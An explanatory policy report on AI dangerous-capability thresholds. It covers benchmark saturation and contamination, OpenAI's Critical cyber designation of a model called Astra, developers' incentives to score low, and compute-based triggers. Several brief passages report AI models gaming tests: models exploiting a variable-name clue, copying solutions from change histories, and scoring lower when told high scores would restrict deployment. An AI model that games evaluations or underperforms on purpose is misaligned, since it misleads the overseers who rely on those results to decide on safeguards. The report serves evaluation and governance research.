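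OpenAI's older capture-the-flag test, in which a hacker must retrieve hidden text, became saturated within about a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on these challenges rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. By September it had retired the capture-the-flag test and a second one, CVE-Bench, as saturated, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Retiring them made sense because OpenAI had used both to assess High capability, and Astra was clearly past that level. OpenAI then needed different tests for Critical capability.

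Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is among 60 text-based benchmarks, which they took mostly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. They turned this ratio, R, into an index:

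saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. If the best model scored 90 percent on that test and the fifth-best scored 86, the index would be 0.86, which is high. With all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.05, which is low. When they used the full number of questions, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how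 many are saturated.

Their index also isn't designed for tests meant to rule out a capability. It can be high even when the top models all score around 10 percent, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Such a test doesn't help much in choosing the best model, but it could be excellent for showing that all of them are below a threshold. Ulurmak and Kurban point out in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that saturation also doesn't prove a test is invalid, because the models may really have mastered the task.

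Keeping the questions private can stop a model from memorising the answers, but it does not seem to prevent saturation, since the model may still learn to do the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though they had only four private ones. SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 19 privately written programs. OpenAI's Astra still solved 99.2 percent of its tasks within four attempts in the first system card to include the test.

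### How testers detect contamination

Saturation can hide how capable a model is, because no score can exceed 100 percent. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that was trained on the answers and still fails is probably well below the threshold, so a failing score can still be used to rule out the capability. A passing score, however, may be a false alarm. A developer may also miss a real risk by wrongly attributing a high score to memorization.

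The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions about events after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data end. Private questions also work as long as they stay private. Testers can then compare the model's scores on the old and new questions, but a lower score on the new ones does not by itself show contamination, because they may be harder.

A second model can help separate these explanations. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the old questions and 60 on the new ones. An older model, whose training ended before either set came out, scores 50 and 40. The new questions seem to be about 10 points harder, so contamination may account for about 20 points of the newer model's 30-point drop. This estimate is rough because the same increase in difficulty can affect strong and weak models differently.

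Testers can also ask a model to recite the answers, or they can read its transcripts for signs that it remembered a solution instead of working it out. OpenAI found such a sign in Astra's results.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI relied on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* described this as a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification. A Critical designation required evidence that Astra could attack hardened systems in ways nobody had shown it, with little or no human help.

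One of the main automated tests was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, then tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

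OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the perfect score as an achievement, but the system card warned that contamination might have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the target flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different flaw that was already public. A model that attacks known flaws from memory could still endanger anyone who hasn't updated their software, but OpenAI's threshold concerns new attacks.

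To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August. Astra's knowledge cutoff is 30 April, so it should not have seen them in training. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score fell from 100 percent to 39 percent on the rebuilt set. It would be wrong to attribute the whole 61-point drop to contamination. ExploitBench gives partial credit and combines the results of five attempts at each flaw, whereas OpenAI describes the new results as rates of complete success. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 20 flaws is more useful, because it shows that Astra's advantage did not depend on memory. But this set still gave the model flaws that someone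 else had found, so it couldn't establish that Astra met the threshold.

The closest evidence was a series of expert-led assessments. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and operating system. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could search the web and use up to 64 helper agents.

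Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked the model to adapt its attack. It succeeded against the public release after another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI cited the evidence as a whole when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, but these assessments carried the decision. They were the only tests in which OpenAI reported that Astra found new flaws in hardened products and turned them into complete attacks without guidance. ExploitBench mainly showed that OpenAI needed to look further. Three other tests supported the finding that Astra was much better than its predecessor:

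| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench, attacking software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, attacking real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber, also produced the best evidence against the designation. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven "Elite" challenges. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, which may explain part of the difference between the two companies' results. The companies may also have set different standards for "hardened".

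Astra's failure against some targets in Irregular's tests makes it less certain that the model could attack "many" hardened systems, as one version of OpenAI's threshold requires, but it doesn't undo the successes OpenAI reported against others. OpenAI described successes against only two systems, and it withheld the products' names to protect users who had not yet received fixes. The designation was still reasonable, because the threshold's other version requires no particular number of targets and Irregular itself found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

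Later evidence from outside OpenAI supports the decision. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to take over a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI intended, so the test does not show that they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and strengthen the network's defences, which it will need to do because its hardest test can no longer put an upper limit on the abilities of models at least as capable as Astra.

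### Two coding benchmarks that failed in 2026

A test may not last even if experts review it carefully. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects, then runs hidden tests on their fixes. OpenAI published it in August 2024 with 500 problems, chosen from 1,699 candidates that were each checked by three software engineers. It became a standard measure of progress in coding. It was not a score trigger, but OpenAI considers tracking this ability an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

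OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

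They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems, or about 82. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for features that the instructions hadn't requested. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84 percent, so the best models were already close to the real ceiling. If a developer had set a cut score of 90 percent, even an extremely capable model would probably have stayed below it unless it had memorized the answers.

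Some models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Faulty tests had lowered scores and contamination had raised them, so OpenAI could not correct a model's score without knowing the size of both errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

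OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's 731 public tasks as giving a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

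Later in 2026, OpenAI audited the replacement and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Newer problems would not prevent this copying, because the answers were available during the test.

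SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, and OpenAI stopped recommending its successor before the end of the year. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Both coding benchmarks were public and popular, so many people could notice their faults. Private trigger tests get much less scrutiny. OpenAI recently retired a private biology test partly because the name of a variable gave a clue to the number of correct answers, which some early versions of its models had found.

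### What can replace a saturated test

Developers usually turn to harder tests first, because these can once again show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. But a model's failure on a harder test is reassuring only if the test is no harder than the dangerous work. For Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological capability with three new ones based on unpublished experimental data. Astra scored below the cutoff on all three and on the test that OpenAI kept. OpenAI acknowledges that choosing cutoffs for the new tests was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the cutoffs.

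Harder tests are also expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark as a set of questions that are most informative when their difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. As models improve, fewer people can write such questions, so the cost of replacing them rises at an increasing rate. Esposito and Zhang assume this pattern instead of deriving it, though it is plausible for specialised biology and hacking. They argue for public investment because a private company captures only part of the benefit of a good test, so it will spend too little on one.

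Their model applies better to rankings than to rule-outs. A ranking needs questions close to the ability of the best models, which keeps rising, while a rule-out needs tasks close to the threshold, which is fixed unless the developer changes it. If developers could write safe tasks as hard as the dangerous work, they would not have to replace them every time models improved, as long as the answers stayed private. They keep replacing their tests largely because they started with ones much easier than that work.

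Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes less work. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, and so below the thresholds that Mythos 5 had not crossed. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, considers this logic sensible but complains that the autonomy tests are "fully saturated" and that Anthropic shows no sign of fixing them. He also notes that Opus 5 is cheaper and faster than Anthropic's larger models. That could matter even if its ability is the same, because an attacker could make more attempts.

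Comparing a new model with an earlier one can show how much danger the new model adds, but not that the earlier one was safe. If there is a 20 percent chance that Anthropic wrongly placed Mythos 5 below a threshold, finding that Opus 5 is equally capable does not reduce that chance. Both models, and any later ones cleared by comparison with them, may then lack necessary safeguards.

Small improvements can also accumulate. Suppose a developer treats a model as comparable if it scores no more than 3 points above the previous one. After five releases, the latest model could score 15 points above the one the developer originally tested in depth. Comparing every model with the same reference model would prevent this drift. The developer would still have to retest the reference model after finding better elicitation methods, and would need an unsaturated test, since two models that both score 100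 percent may have very different abilities.

Trend indices like the one Anthropic uses to measure its pace of progress are less affected when a single test saturates. They can show that a model is well ahead of the usual pace and deserves closer attention, but no index score corresponds to a particular danger. Anthropic's index put Opus 5 at 162.1, on the steeper trend that began with the Mythos models. Yet Anthropic found Opus 5 weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, partly because the company had avoided training it on cyber tasks. An index could also miss a model that was unusually good at hacking for its general ability.

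Expert judgement can consider all of this evidence and allow for the faults in each test, which no fixed formula can do, but it is also the hardest to check. Anthropic attributed some of Opus 5's weakness in biology to wasted effort and a tendency to overcomplicate tasks. Thezvi doubts that these are real limits, because a competent user could correct them with better instructions.

Experts are most convincing when they get a model to do the dangerous task, or something very close to it, in a safe setting. They could check whether Astra's attack on the browser worked, so nobody needed to trust their general impression of the model. When experts fail, as with any other tester, someone else might still succeed with more time or a better method. If OpenAI had relied only on Irregular's tests of fully hardened targets, it might have concluded that Astra was below the threshold.

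## Incentives to stay below a threshold

Tests can understate a model's ability by accident, but when a high score would bring expensive duties, a developer also has a reason to want a low one. This is unusual for AI benchmarks, where developers normally compete for the highest score and critics worry about inflated results.

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" as a means of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people have since interpreted the law much more widely. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the original law concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Researchers have mostly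 measured how benchmark scores relate to one another while developers had commercial reasons to score high. Those relationships may not hold under a law that burdens developers whose models score high.

Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it should be monitoring. In one of his examples, contractors who earned more if their pupils' test scores rose taught the answers to particular questions. He also mentioned rumours that some education programmes gave the initial test in a way that kept scores low, so that pupils would later seem to have improved more. A developer facing a score trigger has a similar reason to want a low result.

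### When a lower score pays

Suppose a trigger applies to any model that scores at least 70 on a test, and complying costs the developer $20 million. Each point of ability is worth $2 million in revenue. The developer can avoid that cost by making the model less capable, so that it scores 69. The table shows when this is more profitable than complying.

| Score at full ability | Revenue lost by dropping to 69 | Cost of duty avoided | Net gain |
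|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $2 million | $20 million | $18 million |
| 75 | $12 million | $20 million | $8 million |
| 79 | $20 million | $20 million | None |
| 85 | $32 million | $20 million | –$12 million |

Developers have the strongest incentive to stay below the threshold when their model would only just reach it, because a slightly lower score would free them from the whole obligation. If many developers did this, scores would cluster just below 70 and few would fall between 70 and 78. Economists call this pattern *bunching*.

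These numbers assume that customers lose something when the score falls. If the developer lowers only the score and sells the same model, and customers never see the test, it loses no revenue. It then saves $20 million whether the model's proper score is 70 or 95, and the main financial deterrent is the risk of being caught. More generally, lowering the score pays if

D > v × d + p × F

where D is the cost of the duty, v is the revenue lost per point, d is the number of points dropped, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. If v is zero and the chance of being caught is 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter the developer. The model leaves out the developer's own wish to avoid a disaster, which may be strong but which a regulator can't observe.

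### Ways to stay below a cut

A developer can stay below a threshold by lowering a model's real ability, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Of the ways to stay below a threshold, only this one makes the model less dangerous. Anthropic's decision to avoid training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks lowered the model's cyber ability. It is unclear whether a threshold influenced that decision, but if one did, it worked as it should.

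A developer can keep a model's score below a threshold by testing it with little effort, which leaves the model's ability intact. The developer might give its staff too little time or computing power, or end the test as soon as the model fails. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from an honest failure to detect the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability, so even a conscientious developer may miss one.

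Developers can also influence which tests count and when they take place. They could rely on an early version of the model, or retire a test when its results become inconvenient. Esposito and Zhang include this kind of influence in their economic model of benchmarks and conclude that a firm has more reason to shape a benchmark when more depends on the scores and when the benchmark's designers are easier to influence. A firm can do this by affecting which tasks go into the test, without changing how the score is calculated. The firms in their model want high scores, but the same reasoning applies to a firm that wants low scores to avoid a duty. The result is theoretical and does not show that any developer has done this.

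A company might also exploit rules that treat every model separately by splitting one product into several specialised models, or by describing a substantially new model as a minor update to one it has already tested. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a related weakness in rules about fairness. Suppose a rule requires at least 70 percent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One system scores 90 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second, and another does the reverse. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random would average 70 percent for both groups, although neither system meets the standard. The paper advises regulators to choose a measure that mixing systems cannot defeat or, if there isn't one, to accept a stricter rule.

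Finally, a company can rewrite a threshold it wrote itself. Anthropic has rewritten its policy, and OpenAI plans to revise its framework. Early thresholds had faults that needed fixing, so these changes don't prove that either company wanted to escape a duty. OpenAI still applied the old wording to Astra, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to escape one.

### Evidence from car emissions tests

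European car tests are a useful comparison because manufacturers first had an incentive to score well and later had one to score badly. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's official fuel-consumption rating, according to a Cato Institute research brief. EU standards and national taxes then began to reward low consumption ratings. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared laboratory ratings with the fuel that cars used on the road and found an average gap of more than 50 percent for 2014 models. According to the Cato brief, which summarizes their study, about 65 percent of the apparent gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false.

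This is close to what Goodhart described, because laboratory ratings became a worse guide to real driving after policy began to depend on them. Much of the manipulation was legal. Fortune's *Europe's carmakers are cheating more and more on their fuel claims* (2016) mentions over-inflated tyres and downhill test tracks, both allowed by the rules.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers often gained overall, because manufacturers passed on some of their savings through lower prices. The extra emissions harmed other people. AI customers could likewise benefit if a developer avoided expensive safeguards, so a regulator shouldn't count on customers to object.

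In 2018 the European Commission accused carmakers of inflating their emissions results on the WLTP, a new laboratory test the EU was adopting. The EU planned to set its 2025 carbon dioxide target 15 percent below results from around 2020, so a higher starting result would make the target easier to meet. If a manufacturer's cars really emit 120 grams per kilometre, a 15 percent cut would bring them to 102. If the manufacturer declares a starting figure 4.5 percent higher than the real one, its target becomes 106.6, and it needs a real cut of only about 11 percent.

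BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that the emissions values carmakers declared on the new test averaged 4.5 percent above the measured ones, while on the old test they were typically about 4 percent below. The 4.5 percent figure comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which examined 114 sets of data. The error changed direction when the incentive did, which is the best evidence that carmakers were responding to the incentive.

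This does not prove that the manufacturers cheated. Davies (2018), in *Fake emissions tests cheat consumers and the environment*, points out that the rules allowed them to declare slightly higher emissions than they had measured, and an unfamiliar test might have made some of them cautious. Davies also describes evidence that cars were tested with depleted batteries and with fuel-saving systems switched off. That evidence seems weaker. *Car manufacturers suspected of cheating emissions tests* traces the finding about one fuel-saving system to a detailed analysis of a single test report. The Commission named no companies, and *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (2018), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes denials from Volkswagen, PSA and the German industry association.

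### Is there evidence that AI developers do this?

There appears to be no public proof that an AI developer has deliberately lowered a score, or tested a model half-heartedly, to avoid an obligation. Critics of OpenAI's ratings after the Hugging Face break-in questioned how the company had applied its threshold, but did not show that it had manipulated a test.

Several decisions suggest that developers do not always try to stay below a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, before they knew that a model required them. A developer determined to avoid duties would probably have assumed that its model was below the threshold. But these duties still allowed the companies to sell their models, so the cost of complying was fairly small compared with the revenue at stake. The same companies might behave differently if a score could stop a release altogether.

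Researchers could use scores or training records from many models to look for bunching just below a threshold, but there are few models to study. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate that about 30 public models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by April 2025. Above that threshold, the EU presumes a model is high-risk enough for its strictest duties. Crossing it was evidently common, but those duties did not begin until August. To detect bunching, researchers would also need to know how many models stopped just short of the threshold.

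### Testing the proposed countermeasures

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests several defences against developers who try to score low on a set of general benchmarks for finding the most capable models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, which had also examined the car tests.

One argument is that reputation discourages developers from scoring low on purpose, because a low score makes their model look weak. This is plausible for benchmarks that developers routinely advertise. It fails for a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, since nobody advertises a high score and a low one looks reassuring. Hacking tests are a mixed case, because OpenAI presented Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench as an achievement. Even for an advertised benchmark, reputation offers little protection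 if the developer can publish its best result for customers and send the regulator a weaker one, so the regulator should compare the two.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would also ban developers from training a model on the test questions, whether to raise or lower its score. If a developer removes dangerous knowledge without using the test questions, a lower score is better evidence that the model has lost some of that knowledge. But the ban doesn't address weak testing, and a regulator needs some way to detect violations.

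Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep hidden test questions to detect when a developer has deliberately lowered a model's score. If a model scored 60 percent on 100 public questions and 75 percent on 100 hidden ones of equal difficulty, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect, so the check is weakest for scores just below the threshold, where developers are most tempted to hold a model back. If a model could score 74 percent but its developer had held it at 69, the regulator would need more than 600 questions in each set before the gap exceeded the usual margin of error.

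A regulator could also look for models that are surprisingly weak at biology for their general ability. A model whose developer had honestly removed dangerous knowledge would show the same pattern, so the pattern could justify an investigation but not a penalty.

Whistleblowers can provide evidence of intent, which no score can. They are most useful when someone has given an improper instruction, such as an order to train the model to fail. But weak testing may happen without such an instruction. If a manager sets a short deadline and the staff stop testing when it arrives, they may not realise there is anything to report.

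The most useful proposal, from Hobbhahn and colleagues, is that the regulator's result should take precedence if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the developer claimed to use, so that nobody has to prove intent. Commission officials suggested something similar for cars when they proposed to set targets from measured values instead of declared ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues would first specify how developers must run each test, including the settings and the number of runs, which leaves little room for weak effort on written questions. They accept that there is more room for it in tests of agents, because the result depends on the software tools the developer provides.

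However, the wording would let a developer choose a weak method and describe it truthfully, and the regulator would get the same low score by repeating it. A better rule would let the regulator use any reasonable method. The regulator would also need enough access and time, which independent evaluators don't always get. Its score could still be too low if the model performs below its ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models scored lower when given information that high scores would restrict their deployment.

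Davies recommends fitting new cars with meters that record how much fuel they use, so that authorities can compare the readings with the test results. Monitoring AI models in use could provide the same kind of independent check, though a dangerous ability may not appear until someone misuses the model.

These measures work better if those who are caught face heavy penalties. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) found that the gap between laboratory and on-road fuel economy grew comparatively little in the United States, where authorities penalise manufacturers that misstate it. The gap grew most in the EU, which had no central authority that could order recalls or impose fines. ICCT attributes the difference to enforcement, which is plausible, although the two markets differ in other ways. AI developers that break a voluntary framework mainly risk damage to their reputation.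 Even where a framework is legally binding, as in California, authorities will find it hard to penalise weak testing if the framework doesn't specify how thorough the tests must be.

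## Training compute as the trigger instead of capability scores

Lawmakers can use *training compute* as the trigger instead of a test score. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can lower a model's score by testing it badly, but that doesn't change the model's training compute. The EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and California and New York also use training compute as a trigger.

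### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text divided into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction. It then needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which are the model's weights. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore roughly

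C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is slightly above the EU's figure and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ in California's law.

The other method calculates training compute from the hardware used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at top speed. If they averaged 40 percent of that speed, 16,000 of these chips would need about ten weeks to complete the same training run. A regulator could check the developer's calculation against the records of the company that rented out the chips.

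The two methods can give different totals if the law doesn't specify what to count. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model above had a trillion parameters but used 100 billion at a time, putting the larger number into the formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times too many. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) recommends including the compute for every expert. That is sensible if it means counting every operation the chips perform, but multiplying all the parameters by all the tokens would overcount.

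### Why legislators like compute

Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan them carefully and can estimate the compute before training starts. Heim and Koessler point out that a law can then require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. A capability test comes too late to trigger these precautions because it needs a model to test.

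Compute is also easy to calculate, and developers normally can't reduce it without making the model worse, at least with a given training method. By contrast, they might be able to lower a benchmark score while keeping the ability it is meant to measure.

Developers that use more training compute also tend to have more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, so a high threshold spares universities and most small companies. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of a 10²⁶ run to about $35 million by 2026.

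*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests cannot account for failures nobody has thought of, whereas a compute threshold at least directs attention to the most heavily trained models. The paper therefore recommends compute as the primary trigger, though it acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for risk.

The public can't check training compute nearly as easily as a regulator with access to records. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, based on comments that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶, which it labels speculative, and it thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. An outsider could not have said with confidence whether Claude Opus 4 took more or less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

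### Objections and replies

Hooker mainly objects that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.51.

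Better algorithms and data make the problem worse. Hooker shows that the best models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled their scores on a public leaderboard in two years, from about 39 to 77 percent. But some of those small models may have used a lot of training compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 80 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion.

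Progress does reduce the compute needed for a given ability, as Heim and Koessler accept. If the requirement halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ will miss it. This is a reason to lower the threshold over time.

There is also a case for raising the threshold, because the number of models above it could overwhelm regulators. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, and combining compute with other measures in an index. A percentile would keep the workload manageable, but it would select the same share of models each year, whether most were dangerous or none were.

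In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how the student could be nearly as capable as the teacher but stay under the compute threshold. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but if the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, every student would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including tiny models that could do very little.

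Reinforcement learning has done more to weaken the case for using training compute as a trigger. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training (the initial training on huge amounts of text) as on post-training (everything after it). Around September 2024, they found ways to get much more out of post-training by teaching models to reason. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match one that had cost $200 million to pre-train.

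Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used these methods to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding, with less training compute. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5. This also weakens an argument in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defended thresholds because the leading language models had consistently used the most training compute.

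Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. OpenAI was short of time, and it could not yet apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. Epoch AI also compared only final training runs. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. The reversal is therefore evidence that a compute threshold can put two models from the same company in the wrong order, but not that compute has stopped mattering.

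It also undermines one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent at most in the ordinary cases they knew of. That was reasonable in early 2024. If a developer now used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, their method would put the model below a 10²⁶ threshold, even though its total is 1.2 × 10²⁶.

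Computing power spent while a model is in use is harder to deal with. A model may do much better if it can reason for longer or make many attempts, but neither adds to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could become as powerful as those above it in this way. There are limits, because a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual computing power might not be able to use most of it. A rule that counted this computing power would depend on what each user does with the model, which a developer can't know during training. Capability scores can also miss these gains if the test budget is small.

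Finally, narrow models can be dangerous with much less compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker notes that one such model had already used six times that much compute without seeming clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler reply that their thresholds are for general-purpose models and that other rules should cover narrow ones. This is a fair defence of their thresholds, but someone still has to write those other rules.

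### Compute and capability scores compared

Heim and Koessler's most important reply is that Hooker underrates compute thresholds used only to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that if a rule only requires registering a model with the government, a false alarm means some unnecessary paperwork. It also suggests that compute and cost may be the only workable triggers until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

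| | Training compute | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Loosely related to danger, and unaffected by safety training | Closer to the danger, but only for abilities the test covers |
| Timing | Known roughly before training starts | Available only once there is a model to test |
| Cost | A calculation from existing records | From cheap automated tests to laboratory trials lasting weeks |
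| Ease of gaming | Distillation, or moving computing from training to use | Weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance or a convenient choice of test |
| Legal certainty | High if the law specifies which operations count | Low unless the law fixes the test, the settings and the cut score |

Training compute is a better trigger than capability scores on every criterion except validity, though its advantage in resisting gaming has shrunk since reasoning models arrived. Validity matters most when the triggered duty is expensive. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute should not be a direct input to high-stakes decisions, and that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes.

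### Using compute first and tests second

Heim and Koessler propose a two-stage design. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Other laws already work this way. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, without assuming that every platform of that size is harmful.

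The first stage can also require a few precautions, such as security during training, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Waiting for test results would leave the model unprotected while it trained.

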